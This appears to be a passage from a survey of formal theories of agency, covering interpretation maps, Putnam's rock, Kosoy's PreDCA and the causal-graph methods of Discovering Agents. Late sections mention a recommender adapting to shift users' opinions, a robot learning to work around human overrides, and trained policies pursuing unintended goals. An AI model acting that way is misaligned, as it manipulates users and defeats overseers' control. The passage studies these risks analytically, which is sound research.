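The proofs are in a companion paper by the same three researchers, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Its basic object is a *transducer*, which consists of a probability distribution over the next output and, for each possible output and input, another transducer. The definition refers to itself and never reaches a simplest case. Coinduction makes such definitions rigorous for endless processes, as ordinary induction does for things built up from a starting point.

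Coinduction suits this problem because replacing a transducer with its successor is the same operation as conditioning on what has just happened, so Bayesian updating is already part of the definition. The main theorem therefore only needs an argument about a single step. If a policy is optimal for some imagined world, then after one exchange the rest of the policy must be optimal for the updated world. Otherwise, one could improve the original policy by switching to a better continuation after that exchange, which contradicts its being optimal. So if a belief and goal are permissible now, their updated versions will be permissible at the next step. McGregor and colleagues say that they could have obtained the same results without coinduction, so using it doesn't change what one can attribute to a system. They chose it because it makes the step-by-step relations clearer and the proofs more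 elegant.

The argument by splicing can fail for agents with limited memory. One example is a driver with no memory who needs to take the second exit on a motorway with endless identical exits. A driver who leaves at each exit with probability $p$ succeeds with probability $(1-p)p$, which has a maximum of $1/4$ at $p = 1/2$, so the best policy without memory is to toss a coin at every exit. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the best solution to the updated problem is to leave at the next one, but the driver still tosses a coin. So although we can attribute the original problem to the driver at the start, we can't attribute the updated problem to the driver one exit later.

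### Every policy has a goal

The companion paper also proves that a policy is the unique best policy for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic policy qualifies by constructing a world for it. In that world, each step has a three in four chance of success as long as the system has followed the policy exactly, and success is impossible after any deviation. A system that follows the policy will eventually succeed, while any other has some chance of deviating before its first success. For example, always swimming left is the unique best policy for a cell in a world where doing anything else makes success impossible. Policies that involve chance are never the only best ones, but they also have permissible attributions. For instance, all policies are equally good in a world where success is impossible.

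McGregor and colleagues do not think that the belief "I must do exactly what I do, or fail" will often help to explain a real agent. But they argue that their theorem calls into question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents by behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do in *Agents and Devices*. The theorem rules out one simple criterion, that a system is an agent if its behaviour is optimal for some goal. It is a weaker objection to a method that penalises complicated goals, because a world built around a complicated policy must specify the whole policy. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank permissible attributions, but they suspect that limits on what an agent can compute may eventually provide a way to do so.

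Beliefs attributed using a teleo-environment are also coarser than human beliefs. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. In a teleo-environment these are the same belief, because they describe the same state of the world.

### Beliefs that cost nothing

Looking at internal states does not rule out empty attributions either. A stone passes the consistency test if we say that in every state it gives a 70 per cent chance to life on Mars, and that its inputs have nothing to do with Mars. Bayes' rule then requires the belief to stay the same whatever the input, and it does. Every machine has trivial interpretations like this one.

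Requiring the belief to change sometimes isn't enough. Virgo and colleagues place no condition on what happens after an input that the machine is certain it will not receive, because Bayes' rule is undefined when the evidence has probability zero. They compare this to how any statement follows from a contradiction in logic. For example, a light switch changes state when someone presses it and otherwise stays as it is. We can interpret it as certain that nobody will ever press it, and as believing in rain when it is on and in sunshine when it is off. While nobody presses it, its belief about the weather should not change, and it doesn't. Each press is an event that the switch is certain won't happen, so any belief is allowed afterwards. Virgo and colleagues mention possible repairs, such as adding conditions that keep beliefs sensible after such surprises, but leave these for later work.

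A belief can also change without depending on inputs. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, extend interpretation maps from probabilities to sets of possibilities and apply them to the internal model principle, a classic result about controllers. The controllers can be consistently interpreted as having beliefs, but these beliefs follow the changing environment without ever using an input. Similarly, the hand of a tide clock keeps up with the sea because the clockmaker chose the right gears, and it would not adjust if the tide were late.

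McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that a system can have many interpretations. They follow Dennett in holding that an observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance, and they think the observer also has choices in how to take it. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) likewise leaves the choice of interpretation map to the observer. Virgo and colleagues add that facts outside the machine might favour one interpretation, for instance if its designer intended it or evolution selected for it. This is reasonable for the coin counter, whose designer might have meant its states to represent Beta distributions. It helps less with a trained network, because its developers chose the training method but not the meaning of each internal state.

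The test is more useful when observers fix the interpretation map beforehand, because they then have much less freedom to adjust a bad interpretation to fit the results. In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment, for example, one could hide part of the grid, then reveal it and check whether the grid map read from the language model changed as Bayes' rule requires.

### Exact updating and given boundaries

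Physical systems are unlikely to pass such a check exactly. If the coin counter can count only to ten, the Beta reading fails at the next head, because the belief should change but the counter's state can't. Noise is a bigger problem. Bayes' rule gives only one updated belief for each input, so if the same state and input can lead to several next states, those states must all carry the same belief. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with separate, countable states can go from any state to any other on any input, all its states must carry the same belief, whatever the probabilities of those transitions. A coin counter with a one-in-a-billion chance at each step of jumping to any other state would therefore have only beliefs that never change, even though it would almost always behave like the original. Living cells are noisy, so an exact test is a poor fit for the bacteria that motivated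 the question.

Biehl and Virgo reply that they adopted exact updating because it lets them be precise, not because they consider it realistic for living organisms. They offer their definition as one example of a possible answer, and expect other assumptions to lead to other notions of an agent. Virgo and colleagues expect similar consistency conditions to exist for approximate inference. Such a condition would have to specify how large an error is acceptable, because if it allowed too much, the dial that moved to 60 per cent would satisfy it.

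Biehl and Virgo also acknowledge that they assume the machine's boundary. Their definition starts with a Moore machine whose inputs and outputs someone has already identified, and they refer readers to work on cellular automata and the free energy principle for ways of finding one. The interpretation map can leave out irrelevant internal detail, because it can assign the same belief to many physical states, but it cannot correct a badly drawn boundary. A turnstile together with its ticket office is also a Moore machine, and so is the crowd outside, if we treat the movement of the arm as its input. The invisible-twin construction makes either one count as an agent, provided that it is deterministic. For *E. coli*, someone must first decide that the phosphate count is part of the state and the sugar is part of the input.

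## Which computations is the world running?

A program comes with its own inputs and outputs, so if an agent is a program, we don't have to find the physical boundary of a cell or a robot before asking what it wants. The agent is wherever the program runs, and if two robots run Emmy's code, she is in both. This approach requires a fact about which programs each part of the world is running. Some philosophers have argued that there is no useful fact of this kind, because any object can count as running any program.

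### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

Suppose a traffic light has three states. Red changes to green, green changes to red, and amber, which appears only when someone has just switched the light on, changes to red. A rock lies on a hillside from 12:00 to 12:04. Radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let $s_1$ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the set for the second, and so on. If we define "red" as $s_1$ or $s_3$ and "green" as $s_2$ or $s_4$,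 the rock goes red, green, red, green, just as the traffic light does. The same method works for any automaton. John Searle made a similar but less detailed claim, that the wall behind him could be seen as running the word processor WordStar.

The definitions of "red" and "green" contain the whole computation here. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that a list of whole numbers would "run" any program in the same way, if we pair the program's first step with 1, its second with 2 and so on. Such a pairing only lists the program's steps, so whoever writes it down must already know them.

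Chalmers doesn't mind that Putnam's definitions are odd, because he sees no objective way to separate natural physical states from unnatural ones. But he objects that they capture only a single run of the traffic light, while an automaton's rule also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:02, it might never have entered $s_3$, so "green" does not reliably lead to "red". The rock also has no state that counts as "amber". To implement the traffic light, it would need one, and it would have to go from there to "red" if anything ever put it there.

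As Chalmers shows, a slightly better rock gets round both problems. Suppose it contains a clock, some part that goes through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, some part that stays at whichever setting it is put in. A mark on the surface could serve as the dial. We can then label the combinations of clock and dial like this:

| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
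| Dial at 1 | red | green | red | green |
| Dial at 2 | amber | red | green | red |

Every change of state now follows the traffic light's rule, including the change from amber, which would happen if the dial were at 2. Chalmers accepts that anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. He thinks this matters little because such automata can only run through fixed sequences, like a wind-up toy.

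Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, because the next state depends on the input. But an object that records all its inputs is in a different state after each input history, so we can again label its states as we like. Chalmers imagines a simple machine that outputs zero whatever it receives. If we add a dial and a record of its inputs, the machine also implements a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we had no stricter definition of implementation, Wentworth's plan to look inside a system would be hopeless, because almost any internal process could be found in anything that behaved in the right way.

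Chalmers's solution is to require structure within states. A computer's state, for example, consists of the contents of many memory cells, and each cell's next value depends on some of the others. He requires each part of the automaton's state to correspond to a separate region of the object, and the rule to hold for every combination of the parts' values, including combinations that never occur. To fake this with records, each region would have to record what was in all the others. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about $5\times10^{47}$ times as long as at the start, so we are unlikely to meet an object that does this.

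The gigantic record-keeper, if it existed, would still count as an implementation. Chalmers thinks it shouldn't, and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves the details open. Requiring separate regions may also be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves the same item from place to place.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program. The dispute is mainly about consciousness. If someone disabled an idle part of a person's brain, it is hard to see why the person's experience at that moment should change, even though the brain would behave differently in other circumstances. This objection to relying on counterfactuals has much less force for agents, because a policy covers every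 possible input, and finding one requires knowing what the system would do with inputs it never received.

Even on Chalmers's account, one object implements many automata at once. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, treats this as a difficulty, since a single object might then have several minds. Chalmers accepts that consequence and compares it to a computer running two AI programs. Listing the programs an object runs is therefore only a first step in finding agents, because many of those programs will have no goals.

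### Beliefs about physics and about programs

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel came to the question from the theory of ideal agents such as AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are about its own observations, so to use physics it needs extra rules that translate the state of the world into, say, the pixels of its camera. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) argues that this gives the agent an absurdly privileged place in the universe. An entirely black image is simple to describe in pixels, so AIXI has to take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of nature change when someone throws a towel over the camera. Kosoy and Appel want hypotheses that describe the world from no particular point of view, in which the agent can find itself by working out where its own code is running.

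Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs. People can be unsure what a program outputs because they haven't worked it out, just as they can be unsure of the hundredth digit of pi. Uncertainty about programs is often connected to uncertainty about the physical world. If a lamp lights up only when a certain calculation gives 1, then anyone who sees the lamp lit learns that the calculation gives 1.

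The *bridge transform* uses such connections to find which facts about programs the physical world determines. We suppose that a program had a different output but the physics stayed the same. If the hypothesis rules out this combination, the physical world depends on that output, and we can say it is running the program. If the hypothesis allows the combination, the physical world may contain no trace of the program.

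Kosoy and Appel work this out for a world with a single program, whose output is 0 or 1. Let $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ be the probabilities of the physical states that go with each output. If we know these but have no idea what the program outputs, the highest probability we can give to the program not running is

$$1-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\phi_0,\phi_1),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If the physical world is just a lamp, the distance is the difference between its two chances of being lit.

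| | Chance of being lit if output is 0 | Chance of being lit if output is 1 | Highest probability that the program is not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp shows the output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp is unreliable | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lamp ignores the output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the lamp can't be lit if the output is 0, so we can infer the output from seeing it lit. The unreliable lamp behaves as if it followed the program 70 per cent of the time and did something unrelated the rest of the time.

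The last column gives only the *highest* probability, because the transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. Even the lamp that seems unaffected by the output might, on closer inspection, have a faint flicker that depends on it. Kosoy and Appel accept this because they want any detail added to the description of the world to narrow down the answer without ever contradicting it.

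The calculation also requires real ignorance of the program's output. Someone who is certain that the output is 1 has already ruled out every world in which it is 0, so the program counts as running everywhere. Kosoy and Appel say that ordinary probabilities have much the same effect, so almost every program would always count as running. They therefore use infra-Bayesianism, which represents ignorance by a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by how well it does under the worst of them. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes it as a way to analyse learners that cannot assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An embedded agent like Emmy is always in this position, because she is smaller than her world.

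On this account, Putnam's rock no longer appears to run a traffic light's program, since changing the program's output would make no difference to the rock. But each hypothesis includes its own connection between programs and physics, so somebody could write one that connects them in Putnam's way. The main defence is to prefer simple hypotheses, as Kosoy and Appel expect their agents to do.

Kosoy and Appel also ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs are running. If a hypothesis assumes some fact about a program, the transform treats the physical world as settling that fact, so the result seems to depend on what the observer already knows. They reply that an agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned the fact, the world contains a record of it. They offer this only as a possible sense in which the matter is objective. The reply doesn't help an outside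 observer studying a recording, because the observer's knowledge is not part of the recorded world.

### Scoring programs as agents

In 2022 Kosoy proposed PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, as a way for an AI system to work out whom it should help and what that person wants. The system would first determine which programs the world is running. It would then score each program $G$ against each possible utility function $U$ by

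$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,U_G(\pi)\ge U_G(G^*)\,\big].$$

Here $G^*$ is the policy that the program follows, and $\pi$ is a policy drawn at random from some distribution $\xi$. $U_G(\pi)$ is the utility expected if the program followed $\pi$ instead. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the program, the score is 10. The 2021 theory contains the same measure, written in terms of losses.

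Since any program scores highly on a goal that demands exactly what it does, PreDCA also penalises complicated goals. The probability that $G$ has utility function $U$ is

$$\Pr(U)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}[U_G(\pi)\ge U_G(G^*)]}\;=\;2^{\,g(G\mid U)-K(U)},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. The exponent $g-K$ also measures how much of an agent the program is.

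Suppose a robot's program makes 20 left-or-right moves in predictable surroundings, so that a policy is just a list of moves. If one random list in 4,096 is at least as good as the program's list for reaching the charger, $g$ is 12. If that goal takes 5 bits to describe, its total is 12 − 5 = 7. The goal "make exactly these 20 moves" has a $g$ of 20, but it takes about 20 bits to describe if the moves follow no pattern, so its total is about 0. Reaching the charger is therefore about $2^7$ = 128 times more probable as the program's goal.

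The choice of $\xi$ strongly affects these totals. Suppose that, in a longer run, the robot makes 200 moves under the control of a 50-bit program that sometimes blunders, and that one random list of moves in $2^{120}$ does at least as well at staying charged. If this goal also takes 5 bits, its total is $120-5=115$. The goal "do exactly what this program does" has a higher total, $200-50=150$. Kosoy and Appel suggest a $\xi$ that favours policies with short programs, which fixes this. The robot's own policy then comes up at random about once in $2^{50}$ draws or more often, so no goal can have a $g$ much above 50, and the total for the copying goal falls to about zero.

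PreDCA then has to find the user among all the agents it has detected. It first looks for precursors, agents that could have prevented the AI system from existing by acting differently, such as whoever switched it on or anyone who could have cut off the electricity. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a system that is switched on in a room with its user. Each can observe what the other does, which creates a much tighter causal loop than the system has with any other agent. The system would serve only the goals the user had before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing what the user wants.

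The 2023 version goes by the name Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy later changed to Computational Superimitation. It comes with a new measure of agency, which looks for a goal and a set of prior beliefs at the same time:

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Big).$$

$M$ is a universal computer, and the agent considers an environment likely if a short program on $M$ produces it. The minimum is over all policies $\pi'$ that achieve at least as much expected utility as $\pi$ under those beliefs. A policy gets a high score if it serves a simple goal, under simple beliefs, so well that no simple program could do as well. The goal of doing exactly what $\pi$ does doesn't give $\pi$ a high score either, since describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing $\pi$.

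Combining the measure with the bridge transform should give what Kosoy calls an agent detector, a mathematical operation that takes any hypothesis about the universe and returns the agents in it. This is very close to what Wentworth asked for. But the proposal is still informal, and Kosoy says she does not know how it would work out in practice for humans.

### What the detector would miss

One commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that the new measure gives low scores to some very capable agents. A policy's score can't be much higher than the length of its own program, because the policy itself is among those that do as well as it does. But a program that searches through all possible plans can be short if it has enough computing time. Kosoy agrees and regards the 2023 formula as a toy model. A realistic version would also count a program's running time, so that a short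 program that runs for billions of years no longer counts as simple.

Counting time would also help with the problem that nobody can calculate these scores. No algorithm computes $K$ for every input, and the expected utilities involve a prior over all computable environments. Kosoy answers that the formulas specify what an AI system should aim for, and that a practical algorithm might approximate them, as learning algorithms already approximate ideal Bayesian reasoning in small problems. Nobody has found such an algorithm yet.

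The goal the detector infers may not be unique either. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must agree up to scale in the neighbourhood of every possible history. Another commenter pointed out that one could change the utilities of events that follow only from actions the agent never takes. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to repair it. The inferred goal also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Kosoy expects this to matter little for strongly agentic policies, a lot for a rock, which has no natural utility function, and an intermediate amount for people.

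*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises the concern that human biases are so numerous and systematic that the method would mistake some of them for preferences. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and a penalty on complicated goals does not obviously solve it. Kosoy thinks people overstate how irrational humans are, and points out that we usually change our behaviour when we learn that it is irrational. That is true of many mistakes, but people can keep making others for years after recognising them, as when someone resolves every night to give up coffee and orders one every morning.

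Another difficulty is that the bridge transform can never rule out that a program is running, and under the theory an agent judges plans by their worst case. An agent that wanted to prevent some program from running, such as a simulation of somebody in agony, would have to assume that it was running whatever the agent did, so this wish could not influence its choices. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more computations never makes things worse, which they call the monotonicity principle. If an agent cares only about the experiences of seeing a red room and seeing a green room, having both must be at least as good as having either one, and no outcome can be worse than having neither. This holds even if the red room is a torture chamber. The principle also implies that no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything, and that creating another, disconnected world can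 never do harm.

Most people disagree, since they can imagine worlds so miserable that nonexistence would be better. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that we should accept the principle. They also suggest that an agent can never be sure that death is the end, so a person who prefers death to some fate may be betting on what comes afterwards. They argue that an AI system that served people's goals in this distorted form might still do little damage, because it would go wrong mainly when the only alternative to destroying everything was something even worse. But the distorted version would still be a false account of what people want. In a note added later to the 2023 agenda, Kosoy wrote that there is now "a seemingly satisfactory solution to monotonicity".

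## Intervening to see whether a system adapts

Nobody can yet compute Kosoy's measure of agency, but an experimenter can move the sugar and see whether the bacterium changes course. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The rock that happens to fit a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

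The definition concerns what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise, so we cannot tell from a recording whether a system meets it. Kenton and colleagues therefore describe which experiments would tell us, and how to work out from the results which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

### Causal graphs and two kinds of intervention

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. To test for an arrow, experimenters intervene by setting a variable themselves, overriding whatever normally determines it, and then see what else changes. Pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" does not bring rain, so there is no arrow from the needle to the weather, even though the two are correlated in recorded observations.

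The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses a direction $D$, ends up at a position $X$, and gets a utility $U$ of 1 if it finds cheese there and 0 if not. The causal arrows run from $D$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $U$. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and otherwise on the left, and the mouse cannot see it.

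Kenton and colleagues give each of these variables a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism $\tilde X$ of $X$ is the slipperiness $p$, the mechanism $\tilde U$ of $U$ is the cheese's usual location $q$, and the mechanism $\tilde D$ of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. The idea comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Lewis Hammond and others, which uses mechanism variables to show how one player's strategy depends on the rules and on the other players' strategies.

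When the graph includes mechanisms, experimenters can intervene in two ways. They can put the mouse in the left square on a single trial, but by then it has already settled on its rule and cannot adapt. Or they can change $q$ for all trials and wait for the mouse to learn where the cheese now tends to be. Only the second, an intervention on a mechanism, tests whether the mouse is an agent, because the mouse can learn about the change.

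### The mouse on the ice

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead. So

$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{right})=pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70,$$

and going left gets the cheese with probability 0.30. The advantage of going right is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which changes sign when either $p$ or $q$ crosses one half.

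| $p$ | $q$ | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

A mouse that learns from experience goes right in the original setting. When the experimenters lower $q$ to 0.1, it learns to go left, so there is an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. It also learns to go left if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, so there is an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. If they lowered $q$ only to 0.6, the mouse would still go right, because right would still be the better choice. A single experiment in which the mouse's behaviour stays the same does not rule out an arrow.

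These arrows run against the order of events. The mouse chooses before it slips or finds the cheese, but its choice depends on the rules that govern both. Ordinary physical mechanisms do not usually depend on each other like this. Air temperature, for example, depends on altitude in the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Much of causal machine learning assumes that all mechanisms are independent in this way. Kenton and colleagues point out that agents violate this assumption, so a dependence between mechanisms is a reason to suspect an agent is present.

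### From experiments to decisions and goals

Their Algorithm 1 checks for arrows between every pair of variables, including mechanisms. To test for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, experimenters fix all the other variables, change $W$, and see whether the probabilities of $V$'s values change. Because the other variables are fixed, any change must be a direct effect of $W$. The method works even when arrows form a loop, as they do when two players each choose a strategy in response to the other's.

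The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about its position only because of the cheese. To separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what is merely useful, Algorithm 1 marks some arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when experimenters have cut $W$ off from everything it affects.
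- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ when they have cut $V$ off from everything it affects.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule meets both conditions. In this model, getting the cheese has no further effects to cut. If the experimenters set $p$ to 0.5, the mouse's choice no longer influences where it ends up, so the mouse stops responding to the cheese's usual location. The arrow from the ice is not terminal. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, where the mouse ends up no longer matters, so the mouse stops responding to the ice.

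The condition about cutting off $V$ excludes some accidental changes in the mouse's rule. Suppose the experimenters make the floor more slippery by chilling the room, and the cold makes the mouse too sluggish to turn. The rule then changes with the ice, but it would change even if the mouse's choices had no effect on anything, so the arrow is not terminal.

Algorithm 2 identifies the agents from the finished graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, $D$ is a decision, $U$ is its utility, and $X$ is neither. The algorithm finds no agents in a chain of causes whose mechanisms never respond to one another.

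### What the proofs assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct decisions, utilities and agents from any system that satisfies five assumptions. Agents must always choose what is best for them, whatever the experimenters have changed. They must break ties in a fixed order, so that they change their policy only when they have a reason to. Experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Only decisions may have terminal arrows pointing to their mechanisms. Finally, each agent must have a decision that affects one of its own utilities, and its decisions and utilities must form a cluster separate from every other agent's.

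Another algorithm does the reverse, converting a diagram of decisions and utilities into a graph of mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues prove that converting such a diagram into mechanisms and back returns the original diagram. Starting from a graph of mechanisms, converting to a diagram and back returns the original graph only if that graph could have come from a system satisfying the assumptions and every mechanism that responds to another also has a terminal arrow pointing to it. A graph of mechanisms can contain information that the simpler diagram cannot show.

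The algorithms are guaranteed to separate agents from non-agents only in systems made up of ideal agents and things that are clearly not agents. The assumption about terminal arrows rules out anything that adapts in the right way without being an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that under weaker conditions the procedure still finds decisions but may also label other variables as decisions. The proof cannot help with a borderline case, because we would have to know whether something is an agent before applying it.

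They also give two examples that violate the assumption about separate clusters. In the first, a robot helps a human and has exactly the human's utility. The algorithm identifies the two as a single agent because terminal arrows connect all their decisions to one utility. In the second, one agent's action affects only the other's utility. For instance, a woman might water her neighbour's plants so that he will feed her cat. Watering the plants helps the cat only by changing the neighbour's policy, and the algorithm ignores that kind of influence, so it labels the woman's decision as a chance variable.

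### The actor and the critic

The most useful example in the paper is a reinforcement learning system with two parts. The *critic* predicts the reward for each possible action, and the *actor* uses these predictions to pick an action. In a one-step version, the critic produces a list of predictions $Q$, the actor chooses an action $A$, the action leads to a state $S$, and the state determines the reward $R$. The actor's utility is the predicted reward for its action, $Y=Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $-(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when the prediction is accurate.

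Suppose the critic correctly predicts a reward of 5 for going left and 3 for going right, so the actor goes left. The experimenters then change the world so that going left gives a reward of only 1. If they hold the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps going left, because the predicted reward for left is still 5. If they let the critic learn, its prediction for left falls to 1 and the actor switches to right. So there is an arrow from the world's mechanism to the critic's and another from the critic's to the actor's, but none directly from the world's to the actor's.

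Algorithm 2 therefore finds two agents, an actor whose goal is high predictions and a critic whose goal is accurate ones. Neither has the reward as its goal, although the system as a whole clearly works to obtain it.

This matters for predicting what an AI system will try to influence. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to the team that the system could reasonably be drawn with the critic as its only agent. Standard rules for reading such diagrams would then imply that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, which is false in practice. Kenton and colleagues reply that the experiments would have shown that the actor is also an agent, and that the rules for single-agent diagrams don't apply to a system with two. They also note that if the model includes only the action, the state and the reward, it contains one agent, whose goal is reward.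 They describe both pictures as accurate, but they don't prove that the simpler one follows from the detailed one.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves this. It defines a simple model as a valid summary of a detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome always gives the same answer as translating the intervention into the simple model and working out the outcome there. The paper shows that the one-agent model of the actor and critic is a valid summary in this sense, and that its agent responds to every change in the way that gets the most reward.

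### Diagrams that hid a dependence

Causal diagrams of AI systems are meant to show developers what a system has an incentive to do. Kenton and colleagues found mistakes in some earlier diagrams, including some by members of their own team. One mistake concerned systems that recommend content, which might learn to push users towards extreme opinions because the clicks of people with such opinions are easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and others had proposed that the system should instead maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The diagram of this proposal showed no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

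Whether the proposal is safe depends on where the predictions come from. If developers fit them to past data, as is common, a change in how people react to recommended content will alter the data, then the predictions, and then what the system recommends. The recommender thus adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which is the kind of influence the proposal was supposed to prevent. If the predictions are made another way, this may not happen. The original diagram is the same in both cases, which differ only in the arrows between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust diagrams that omit these arrows only when nothing except decisions has a mechanism that responds to other mechanisms.

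In a second example, a human can override a robot's actions. An earlier diagram drew the robot's policy as an ordinary variable, with an arrow from the override to the policy. This could suggest that the robot sees whether the human has overridden it before it acts. Drawing the mechanisms separately makes it clearer that the arrow means the way overrides work affects which policy is best for the robot, even though the robot does not observe the override. A robot that learns to take overrides into account may also learn to work around them.

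### Groups that adapt as one

Jørgensen and colleagues then ask when a whole group is an agent, because several simple AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has alone. They first address the familiar problem that anything counts as an agent if its utility function can assign the same value to every outcome. They call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

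They then prove that if none of a group's parts ever changes its policy, the group cannot be a non-trivial agent either. The proof requires that every possible change to the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the simple model does not merge different inputs to the decision. This is their only result of this kind, and they would like a fuller theory of when agency can emerge from parts.

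They also ran a simulation with five countries and a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen's utility has the form

$$U=a\,q-b\,q^2-d\,Q^2,$$

where $q$ is the country's own pollution, $Q$ is the world's, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary from person to person. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' appetite for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. For comparison, they also predicted that nothing would change.

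| Voting method | Error if each country is an agent | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting uses payments to make honesty worthwhile and picks the level that gives a country's citizens the greatest total utility. A sum of formulas of the form above has the same form, so it is unsurprising that treating the country as an agent worked here. The result for median voting is more informative, because that method does not maximise a total and the error still fell by 88.6 per cent. Treating the country as an agent did not help when a random citizen decided, but part of that error must be due to chance, since no model could predict which citizen would be chosen.

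### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat turns on a heater when the room is cold. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep turning it on and make the room even colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues say it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewired heater, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent.

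They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen once training ends, so it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Training in the changed world would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, while the policy on its own generally does not. Kenton and colleagues regard the need to include the creation process as an important insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. They admit that including it may seem inconvenient.

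That is right about thermostats, and it explains why it feels natural to say that a thermostat "wants" a warm room. It is less helpful for deciding whether a trained system is safe. Suppose the cheese is always on the left during training, and the policy learns just to go left. Moving the cheese during training would produce a different policy, so experiments on the training process would reveal an agent that wants cheese. Yet the finished policy goes left even when the cheese is on the right. Experiments that include the creation process identify what that process was selecting for, and as Levine notes, trained systems often end up with a different goal.

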